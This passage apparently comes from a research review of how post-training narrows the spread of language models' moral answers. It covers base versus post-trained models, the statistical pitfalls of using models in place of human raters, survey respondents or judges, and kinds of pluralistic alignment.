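S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

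so 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming an even split.

Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on the questions people agreed on most. The gain shrank steadily as people became more divided, and disappeared when the entropy of their answers reached about 0.8 of its maximum, which is a split of about 76% to 24% on a yes/no question. On more divided questions, the base models did better. The correlation between human entropy and the gain was −0.94 across averages for groups of questions. Results for single questions would be more scattered.

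As with the forum dilemmas, some of this pattern comes from how error is calculated, because a model that predicts an even split for every question has the smallest error where people are most divided. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so near-even predictions could explain part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that post-training lowered the score by 1.74 points by making the model's predictions more concentrated (lower in entropy) and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably through better instruction-following. But they read the base models' answer probabilities directly and asked the post-trained models to state percentages, because the post-trained models' own answer probabilities matched people much less well. The drop for sampled answers was therefore probably greater than 1.74 points.

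In the same study, Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, doesn't have this drawback. It predicted people better than its base model did and kept the base model's ability to represent divided answers. But its overall score was only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measures the probability each model assigns to people's actual choices. In almost every pair, the base model assigned those choices a higher probability than its post-trained version did, even when the post-trained version was trained to reason. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the base models matched people better with each generation, but the gap between base and instruction-trained models also grew.

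### Convergence before post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn to converge before post-training, which then reveals and strengthens the tendency. They first collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families. After imitation training alone, the average similarity between responses was above 0.7 for most prompts, and later stages raised it little. This part of the study left out the base models, so it can't separate the effect of imitation training from what the models had already learned.

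To do that, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors that showed the required format, "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images that models usually choose for them. The trained model still had a favorite image for four of the five topics. The examples taught it only the format, so the favorites must have come from earlier training.

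They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48–92% of later responses. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1–12%. Food metaphors such as "time is a sandwich" had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of responses. The model learned an implausible metaphor only when the data contained five to seven copies of it.

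Base models also converged with some prompts. Given only the start of a sentence about time, Llama's base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of responses. With the same prompt, the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of responses. The effect was weaker for other topics, such as nostalgia, where the most common image appeared in only 16–31% of responses.

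These results show that base models have the same favorite answers, but they don't rule out post-training as a cause of the narrowing. The base model gave varied answers to a plain prompt and repetitive ones when it wrote as an assistant, and post-training makes writing as an assistant the default.

Post-training can also change which answer a model gives most often. The most common image sometimes differed between the base, lightly trained and finished versions of Llama 3.1. This rules out the explanation that post-training only makes a model more likely to give the answer that was already its most common.

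Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its training text may have contained more instruction-like material. If base models now learn from text that assistants wrote, some of their convergence comes from the post-training of earlier models. Comparing a new model before and after post-training would then attribute this inherited effect to the base model. The study included no human answers or moral questions, and it tested metaphors on only five topics.

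All three base models that Jang and colleagues compared across families missed both uneven five-way targets even before post-training, with distances of 0.30–0.37. These errors don't show that the base models' answers varied too little, because spreading the answers evenly over the five options would have given distances of 0.40 and 0.30.

Evidence about morality itself is less direct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models already distinguished all five moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, in their internal representations. Post-training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family. This shows that moral distinctions come from text prediction, but it doesn't show how much a base model's verdicts vary. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found nearly the same distribution of Kohlberg's moral stages in models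 with different kinds of post-training. All of them had at least been trained to follow instructions, so the common pattern could have arisen during that training or earlier.

### What share post-training explains

Three of the studies allow a rough calculation of how much changed after the base stage.

| Measure | Models | Base | Post-trained | Change after the base stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
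| Variety of text on PRISM (Karouzos and colleagues) | Olmo 3 7B, two versions | 0.408 | 0.090–0.091 | 78% of the variety lost |
| Distance from requested splits (Jang and colleagues) | Four models, 7B–8B | 0.19–0.24 | 0.34–0.54 | 44–62% of the final distance |
| Distance from survey answers in emulation (Grief-Albert and colleagues) | Three pairs, 7B–32B | 0.25–0.27 | 0.37–0.46 | 33–43% of the final distance |

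The percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The first doesn't compare models with people, and it also counts the removal of bad responses. The other two measure error of every kind, not only a lack of spread. None of the studies reports how the spread of repeated moral verdicts changes from one stage to the next, so the share in the formula (B − P) / (H − P) is unknown for moral questions.

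Evidence from open models of up to 32 billion parameters indicates that post-training removes most of the variety in their text, but accounts for between a third and three fifths of their error in reproducing a distribution. The rest of the error was already present in the base models.

These figures may not apply to the strongest models, whose developers use more post-training and keep its data and methods mostly secret. The trend is also unclear. The gap grew over successive generations of Qwen, but GPT-5.4 came closer to a requested 70/30 split than the other recent models Jang and colleagues tested.

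Outside researchers can't determine how much of the narrowing comes from post-training just by comparing finished models with each other. They would also need the unreleased base models and copies saved partway through training. Madur suggests that different post-training methods could explain why five leading models had different moral preferences, but notes that the study can't test this. Those models also differ in training text, size and design.

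AI companies can compare their post-trained models with the base models. Marks and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their coin-flip experiment. A developer could ask every saved stage of a model the same set of moral questions and publish the share of each answer without releasing the base model.

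## Language models in place of human raters

Researchers, companies and AI developers use language models for work that human raters used to do, such as testing questionnaires, predicting the results of experiments, labeling text and judging other models' answers. Models finish in minutes and cost much less than people. Their moral answers vary less than people's, and how much this matters depends on the task.

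### The argument for substitution

The case for replacing people rests on three premises:

- A model's average answers match people's average answers.
- The task needs only averages.
- The match also holds for items that nobody has yet put to people.

If all three are true, a model can stand in for a group of raters even though its own answers barely vary.

The best-known evidence that models' average moral ratings match people's is a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, which compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correlation was 0.95. In a 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues found correlations from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5 on 144 scenarios, and from 0.89 to 0.95 on the 72 scenarios they had newly written.

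Models can also predict some experimental results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large tests. Cui and colleagues tested models on 156 experiments in psychology and management, and Hewitt and colleagues tested them on 70 survey experiments. Effect sizes in models and in people had a correlation of about 0.5 in the first test and 0.85 in the second. In Cui and colleagues' test, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and two colleagues published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature* in August 2026.

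In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans new pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The lives differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The human results were not yet public, so the model could not have memorized them. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

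That result is impressive, but a lack of variety helps a model in this kind of test, as it does when researchers score simulated respondents on individual answers. The model still had to identify the life most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues present such answers as a complement to existing methods of studying preferences, not a full substitute for them.

### High correlations and wrong averages

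A correlation shows whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's, but not how far apart the two sets of ratings are. If people give three acts average ratings of −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although two of the model's ratings are off by two points.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and his team compared predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

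Schröder and colleagues published ratings for 30 scenarios from the 2023 study, and these show the same problem. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.99 with people's average ratings, but they were more extreme than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios. They differed from people's averages by a mean of 0.9 points on a scale from −4 to 4. For comparison, when Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their own human sample in half, the two halves' averages typically differed by 0.23 points.

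The 30 scenarios also made a high correlation easy to achieve, because people rated every act as clearly good or bad. A rater who wrote only +1 for the good acts and −1 for the bad ones would also have had a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages. Such correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish between acts of similar severity.

Models match people less closely on questions where the typical answer is harder to guess. GPT-4.1's estimates of average answers about family and gender roles in 32 countries correlated only 0.60 with the real averages. Suchecki and Florès found that 80% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's simulated Europeans and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of the real people.

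The widest test so far covers economic preferences, such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, a preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, reports a simulation of a survey of 74 countries. Eight models answered as about 70,000 real participants, using each person's demographic details, location and language. The models reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability, and modestly matched the answers of individual participants.

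The match was worse for whole countries than for individuals. Averaging normally improves a match because random errors cancel out, so this result suggests that the models made similar errors for many people in the same country. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary of the published study, the models recovered only about half of the cultural dimensions in the data. A good match with American averages on plain moral scenarios therefore doesn't justify using a model to compare countries.

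### Thirty reworded scenarios

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the match extends to new items by changing a few words in each of the 30 scenarios to alter its meaning. For example, someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did so "to shave him". The 374 American participants rated either the original or the reworded scenarios. Four models, including Centaur, the version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, rated both sets ten times.

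| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 points |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 points |
| People | – | – | 2.20 points |

People disapproved of a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners, rating it −1.35 on average. GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.81, almost the same as its rating for a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize to similar wording more than to similar meaning.

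Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They asked people how confusing each scenario was, and the reworded set scored 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied reduced it to 0.44, which is not statistically significant.

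That adjustment may remove too much. People's ratings vary when a scenario is controversial as well as when it is confusing, and doing badly on controversial scenarios is the weakness in question. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with no difference and with the full original difference. The prisoner scenario is clear, so confusion can't explain the error on it.

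Dillion and colleagues' own new scenarios are better evidence for the models. These also changed morally important details, but they described coherent situations, and the models' errors were not reliably larger than on the originals. Newer models can evidently rate unfamiliar versions of ordinary scenarios. Researchers would have to test them on unusual items to learn whether they can rate those too, and few have done so. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, and only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios.

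### What lost spread does to statistics

Many tasks that seem to need only an average also use the spread of the answers. Psychologists, for example, often report the effect of a change as Cohen's d:

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation

When answers vary less, their standard deviation falls, which makes the effect look larger even if the averages stay the same. In one scenario from Schröder and colleagues' data, for example, a student copied a classmate's exam answers, and in the reworded version the student copied notes about the exam.

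| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Average rating, notes | −1.27 | −2.37 |
| Difference | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| Standard deviation, both versions combined | 2.06 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's d | 0.47 | 5.9 |

The model's difference was about 1.5 times as large as people's, but its standardized effect was 12 times as large. Lack of spread in the model's answers probably also explains much of the model's effect of 9.25 in Park and colleagues' experiment, compared with 0.78 for people. Dividing the model's difference by people's standard deviation would give a more sensible 0.70 here, but that requires human data.

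An inflated effect size can lead a researcher to recruit too few people for a later study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47, the researcher needs about 70 people per condition. A researcher who expected an effect of 5.9 would calculate that three are enough.

Low spread in a model's ratings also makes a wrong average look precise. If GPT-4o-mini rated the exam scenario 1,000 times with the same standard deviation of 0.17, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.01 points, even though the model's average was 1.56 points from people's average.

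Shared errors cause a similar problem when a researcher counts each model answer as a separate rater. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The average of n raters then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

so n raters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 raters with ρ = 0.6, that is 100 / 60.4, or about 1.7.

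| Number of raters | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adding raters can't raise the effective number of independent raters above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors. Human raters share errors too, for instance if they all come from one country, but repeated runs of one model share all of that model's biases, and models from different companies share some biases. Raters who agree because they are all right are not redundant in the same way, so researchers can estimate ρ only if they know the right answers or have human ratings for comparison.

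### Correction with a small human sample

A researcher can correct a model's average by checking some of its answers against people's. Suppose a model predicts how each of 10,000 people would answer a yes/no question, and 80% of its predictions are yes. The researcher then asks a random 200 of these people, and the share who answer yes is 12 percentage points lower than the model predicted for those 200. The corrected estimate is 80% minus 12 points, or 68%.

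The error of this estimate depends mainly on how much the differences between model and human answers vary from person to person. If the model were wrong by exactly 0.12 for everyone, checking one person would be enough. With yes/no answers, each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of the differences is the share of people for whom model and person disagree, minus 0.12². The squared standard error is approximately

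variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the model's answers / 10,000

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human answers alone | 0.033 | 200 |
| Correction, model and person disagree in 18% of cases | 0.029 | about 260 |
| Correction, model and person disagree in 32% of cases | 0.039 | about 140 |

In the last row, the researcher would have done better to ignore the model. A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the model's answers a weight, λ. It starts from the human average and subtracts λ times the difference between the model's average for the checked people and its average for everyone. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction and a weight of 0 leaves the model out. With the best weight and a very large number of model answers, n people are worth

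n / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's, case by case. At r = 0.28, which is what Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini, 100 people would be worth about 109. Making them worth 200 would take a correlation of 0.71.

The correlation of 0.97 between average ratings of scenarios doesn't show whether the model can distinguish one person's answer from another's. A model that gives everyone the same answer to a question adds nothing to the estimate for that question. Low spread in the model's answers therefore makes correction necessary and also limits how much it helps.

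The gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective human sample size to at most 11,275. The formula, adjusted for the number of model answers, implies a correlation of about 0.35. In two large social surveys, another team combined model answers with 100 human ones and gained at most 14%.

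Hullman and colleagues also examine when researchers can skip the correction and just show that a model matched people on some earlier items. They set out two conditions, based on work by Ludwig and colleagues. First, the relevant scenarios must not appear in the model's training data, because the model could otherwise match people on the checked items from memory. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Outsiders can rarely verify the first condition because the leading companies don't publish their training data. Researchers can't verify the second without the human answers that the model was supposed to replace.

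A researcher who can list all the scenarios of interest can get around the training-data problem by checking the model on a random sample of them. The sample shows how accurate the model is on the whole list, even if it has memorized some of the scenarios. But this check measures only how accurately the model predicts answers, and an accurate model can still distort a comparison between groups.

For these reasons, Hullman and colleagues consider a record of past matches good enough for exploration, but not for a study meant to settle a question. For that they prefer statistical correction, but the people in the checked sample must represent the population of interest or be weighted to match it, and no method guarantees an unbiased result in any one sample. A researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's bias accurately may find that those answers are sufficient on their own.

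### Piloting, averages and effects

Piloting a questionnaire is the safest use, because people still answer the final version. Dillion and colleagues asked models to predict how confusing people would find each scenario. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's own ratings, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5. The set included the strange scenarios about trees and kittens, which may have made the task easier. A model that flags unclear questions is useful even if its moral ratings don't vary at all, and checking a question it flagged by mistake takes the researcher only a few minutes.

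A model can also give a rough first estimate of an average, preferably by estimating it directly. The risk is lowest when the researcher only wants to know which of two very different items people will like more. Researchers who publish a figure for what a population thinks need at least a small human sample to correct the level of the model's estimate. For an important question, the modest saving from using a model may not justify the extra complexity.

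Measuring an effect with language models is harder. In Cui and colleagues' test, models reproduced 81% of the effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose a researcher uses a model to screen 100 ideas, 20 of which would work. At those rates, the model would approve 16 of the 20 good ideas and 66 of the 80 bad ones. About 20% of the approved ideas would work, the same share as before the screening.

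These are the highest rates among the models in the test, and some of the human results may have missed small but real effects. Ranking ideas by predicted effect size could also work better than screening them by significance, since predicted and actual sizes are correlated. But the smallest effects are the most likely to come out in the wrong direction, and many effects in social science are small. The success rate in Cui and colleagues' test fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

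*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared language models with 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in a test of 11 climate interventions. The models reproduced the patterns in people's attitudes but got the interventions' effects wrong. Models can therefore help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but they can't replace the experiments.

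### Describing minorities

Language models are least reliable as substitutes for people from hard-to-recruit groups, where substitution is most tempting. Personas can exaggerate the differences between groups and erase the disagreement within them. Chen and colleagues examined how this would affect an organization that uses simulated respondents to choose which group to target. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the international questions, the models produced a split between groups where real people had none in up to 41% of cases.

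Hullman and colleagues also cite research by Wang and colleagues on what it is like to have a certain identity. When models answered as members of a group, their answers were often closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said.

A correction for the whole population can't fix a model's description of a minority. A random sample of 200 people includes only ten members of a minority that makes up 5% of it. Even if the differences between model and human answers had a standard deviation of only 0.4, the standard error for the minority would be about 0.13, too large for most purposes. Correcting the description of a minority requires a sample of that minority, an expense that using a model was meant to avoid.

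### Labeling disputed items

Researchers and developers often need labels for thousands of texts, such as whether a comment is insulting. If informed people nearly always agree on the label, a model's lack of variety does little harm. But errors that are rare overall can distort a comparison. Suppose people label 20% of the comments from each of two political parties as insulting. A model wrongly flags 10% of all the comments from one party and misses insults in 10% of all the comments from the other. The model is 90% accurate for both parties, and its overall rate of 20% is correct, but it labels 30% of one party's comments as insulting and only 10% of the other's. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

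When people disagree about an item, a single label discards information about how they split, whether it comes from a model or from a majority of human raters. An item on which raters split 55/45 can get the same label as one on which they split 99/1. A minority's view can disappear. If a fifth of the raters belong to a group in which 90% find a comment insulting, and only 30% of the other raters agree, then 42% of all raters find it insulting and the majority label is "not insulting".

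A model trained on such labels can't recover the disagreement. Developers commonly train a classifier to minimize

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where q is the share of raters who chose a label and p is the probability that the classifier gives it. The minimum is at p = q, so training on the raters' shares would teach the classifier to give 42% for that comment. After the majority vote, q is 0, and the same training pushes the probability towards 0. Keeping every rater's label, with some record of who gave it, avoids the loss at almost no cost once the developer has paid the raters.

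Replacing human raters with a model makes the loss of disagreement harder to notice. A 60/40 split among human raters is visible in the data, but if a model gives the same label in 98% of runs, the item looks settled. Asking the model what share of people would choose each label may recover some of the disagreement, but that estimate also needs checking.

Developers can then pass the narrowing on to new models. Suppose the first model learns from people's preferences, each later model learns from the preferences of the one before, and all of them start with an even split between two answers. At β = 0.5, the formula for preference training squares the odds at each step. The values developers typically choose for β narrow the answers much more. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the first model gives it 69% of the time, the second 84% and the third 96%.

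This outcome is avoidable. Imitation training doesn't make the teacher's most common answers even more common in this way, although it can't restore a view that the teacher no longer expresses. Developers can also mix in new human data at every stage.

### Judging answers and acting as a jury

Language models can judge other models' answers well on criteria that people could check and agree on, such as whether a summary contains a certain fact. On contested questions, a judge with narrow preferences changes the result. If people prefer one of two reasonable answers 60% of the time and the judge picks it 98% of the time, a modest majority looks nearly unanimous. A developer who uses the judge's choices for training would then treat the less popular answer as a mistake.

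More contested questions should therefore get more human checking. Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how much is needed, because easy cases can dominate it. If 90% of cases are easy and the judge always agrees with people on those, it can reach 95% agreement while doing no better than a coin flip on the rest.

A jury of models is supposed to reduce such errors by voting. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if all nine always make the same errors, it is right only 70% of the time. Shared errors can also make a unanimous verdict misleading. Suppose each judge votes to convict 90% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones. One vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.5. Three votes to convict multiply them by about 91 if the votes are independent, but still by only 4.5 if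 the judges always agree.

Repeated runs of one model therefore make a poor panel, although they can show how stable the model's answer is. Models from different companies make a better panel if their errors differ, but they often agree, as they did on some of Patel and colleagues' legal questions. A panel of models can reasonably judge the clear cases and refer the disputed ones to people. But models can agree on a case that divides people, so people should also judge a random sample of the cases on which all the models agreed.

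## Whether a model should reproduce human disagreement

A survey researcher who replaces respondents with a model needs its answers to disagree as much as people's do, so low diversity is a failure in that use. It may be an advantage when the model gives advice. If 70% of people find it acceptable to lie to a dying relative and the model's answers split the same way, two users who described the same situation would get opposite advice 42% of the time.

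An adviser can also convey disagreement by telling every user that people are divided over such lies and explaining why. Its answers would hardly vary under repeated sampling, but each user would learn about both sides.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can reflect people's different values:

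- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that someone requests, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a particular value.
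- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

A model can achieve any one of these and fail at the other two. The table shows how three imaginary models answer the question about the dying relative.

| Model's behavior | Presents the range | Takes a requested viewpoint | Matches the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains both positions every time, even when asked to argue for one | Yes | No | No |
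| Says yes by default, but argues well for any position on request | No | Yes | No |
| Says only "yes" in 70% of conversations and "no" in 30%, whatever viewpoint the user requests | No | No | Yes |

Post-training may replace distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary as people's do, with Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several reasonable views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity to post-training removing poor content and merging several views into one longer response.

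Each aim also has risks. Presenting every reasonable answer can create false balance, in which a weakly supported view looks as strong as a well-supported one. A model that takes on a group's viewpoint may produce a stereotype of that group. A model that matches a population would repeat harmful opinions as often as its members hold them, and the developer would first have to choose the population. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that studies comparing models with opinion surveys don't argue that the distribution of human opinion is neutral.

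Matching a population doesn't always require a wide spread of answers. If 98% of people condemn an act, a model that condemns it in 98% of runs matches them exactly. Matching the whole population also doesn't guarantee that a model represents the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would still match the overall 50/50 split, but its total variation distance from each group would be 0.6.

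### The case for a steadier judge

Some of the variation in people's answers isn't worth copying, because people misread questions, lose concentration and waver. Someone who decides the same case one way on Monday and the other way on Friday has made a mistake at least once, unless the two options are equally good. A careful judge's answers would vary less, so a model whose answers vary little might be an improvement on the people it learned from.

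People change their moral answers, mostly on hard cases. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The main results of the larger study come from 52 people, who saw six pairs of patients twice per session. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 were consistent every time on all six pairs.

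Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. On the contested pairs, participants took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case choosing differently on different days was not a mistake.

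The published figures allow an estimate of how much of the disagreement came from people changing their own answers. On the most evenly divided pair, two answers from the same person would match about 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for two answers from different people. Across the three contested pairs, variation within people made up roughly 40% of the total variance, close to the 39% that Ahn and colleagues attributed to noise in a much broader survey.

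But removing this wavering would reduce the disagreement by less than 40%. If everyone always gave their usual answer, most of the variation within people would become variation between people. The table shows estimates of the resulting splits, assuming that people on both sides waver equally often.

| Contested pair | Observed split | Average consistency | Split if everyone were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
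| 1 | 63/37 | 85.8% | 68/32 |
| 2 | 53/47 | 86.4% | 54/46 |
| 3 | 72/28 | 87.9% | 79/21 |

The argument for a steadier judge supports a low spread in the answers of a single adviser, but not in those of a model that stands in for a population. Perfectly steady judges would still disagree with each other about these patients almost as much as real people do.

People's views are more settled than another result from the same study seems to suggest. Boerstler and colleagues trained statistical models to predict participants' choices. The predictions matched for 80% of all possible pairs of patients when the models were of the same person in different sessions, and for 73% when they were of different people. This method makes people look less consistent than they are, since even an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule scored only 89%. The comparison between people also used models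 trained on all of each person's sessions, which reduces random error and probably makes the gap between 80% and 73% look too small.

Some changes in a person's answers are improvements. In the later study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues estimated, for each session, how much weight each participant gave to each feature of the patients. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone don't show which. A developer who treated every change as noise would therefore also discard answers that people had reconsidered.

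### Disagreement for good reasons

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable, well-informed people can still disagree. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they apply them. More careful thought would not remove these causes, so on this view not all of a population's disagreement comes from mistakes.

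In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain their choices between kidney patients. Participants gave the patients' features different weights, and half used thresholds or similar rules to decide when a feature mattered. Four changed their opinions during the discussion, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. Inattention can't explain the reasons people gave, but those reasons aren't necessarily good ones.

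Removing reasoned disagreement also removes information. Suppose a hospital consults a model about the pair of patients that split people 53/47, and the model picks Patient A in every run. The hospital wouldn't learn that nearly half the public would choose Patient B, or what they would object to. It would need to know both to write a policy it could defend to the patients who lose out.

Rawls's argument doesn't cover every disagreement. Some people hold their views out of prejudice or because they believe something false, and a model that reproduced all human disagreement would reproduce those views too. So someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues define reasonable views partly by popularity, so a common prejudice could qualify, while a strong argument that few people have heard might not. They allow for further restrictions, such as safety rules, but these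 give the developer more control over which views users see.

### Consistency and correctness

Low variation in a model's answers doesn't show that they are right, because a judge with a fixed bias is as consistent as one who is always correct. Models that share a bias can also agree on a wrong answer.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes a case in which models largely agree with each other and disagree with most people. The study tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. People and models held that patient about equally responsible for the behavior, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient. The models usually chose to allocate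 it at random, and they rated allocation based on past behavior as unfair.

The models may agree because they are applying a sound principle, that people have an equal claim to care however they became ill, or because similar post-training taught them all to avoid penalizing anyone for their habits. Extended reasoning made them, if anything, more likely to choose at random, but that could come from better moral thinking or from applying the trained tendency more thoroughly.

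The models in the earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues hardly ever chose a coin flip, even though the patients could differ in their drinking. The two studies used different questions and partly different models, but a preference for chance that depends so much on the setup is weak evidence of a considered principle. The human majority could be wrong too. Deciding whether responsibility for an illness should affect a patient's claim to treatment takes an argument, which counting either group's answers can't provide.

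### One adviser for very many people

A person with firm views on lying to the dying might advise a few friends, who also hear from others, while a model with equally firm views might advise millions. If a million people each asked a different person, and 30% of those advisers opposed lying, about 300,000 people would hear advice against it. If they all asked a model that opposes lying in 2% of runs, only about 20,000 would.

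Relying on one adviser also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 people consult 1,000 independent advisers, each of whom is wrong 10% of the time. On a typical question, about 100 people get bad advice. If they all consult one adviser who is wrong on 10% of questions, all 1,000 get bad advice on one question in ten. The average number of people misled is the same, but with a single adviser nobody hears a different answer that could expose the mistake.

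In an opinion article, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that widespread use of the same few models could make people write, see the world and reason more alike. They cite several measured effects on users:

- When people wrote about social media with a model that researchers had designed to favor or oppose it, they tended to write in line with the model. Their own opinions also shifted in a later survey.
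- People who used ChatGPT to generate ideas had more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more similar.
- After a model polished people's writing, it was harder to predict the writers' politics, personality, gender or age from the text.

None of these results shows that a population's moral opinions have become more alike. The social media experiment shows that a model can persuade people, but its models pushed users in opposite directions, which could have made their opinions less alike. The other two results concern text and ideas that people produced with a model's help, so they don't show that the same people think more alike when they aren't using one.

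Sourati and colleagues expect that billions of users will gradually converge, and that their writing will enter the training data of later models and strengthen the effect. They argue that models differ from books and schools because readers and students have to absorb ideas and adapt them, whereas a model can supply finished reasoning. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that long-term studies are lacking. They also accept that some standardization helps, for example by making coordination easier or reducing bias against people who write in nonstandard dialects. A direct test would be to give some people regular access to one adviser and others access to a variety of advisers, then compare how much each group's moral answers vary after several months.

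### How much of the range models present

A model giving advice could limit this risk by showing each user the range of reasonable views. Few researchers have measured how well models do this. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose views the model should reflect. Only four of these papers examined whether models present the range of views, and none did so for particular countries or subgroups.

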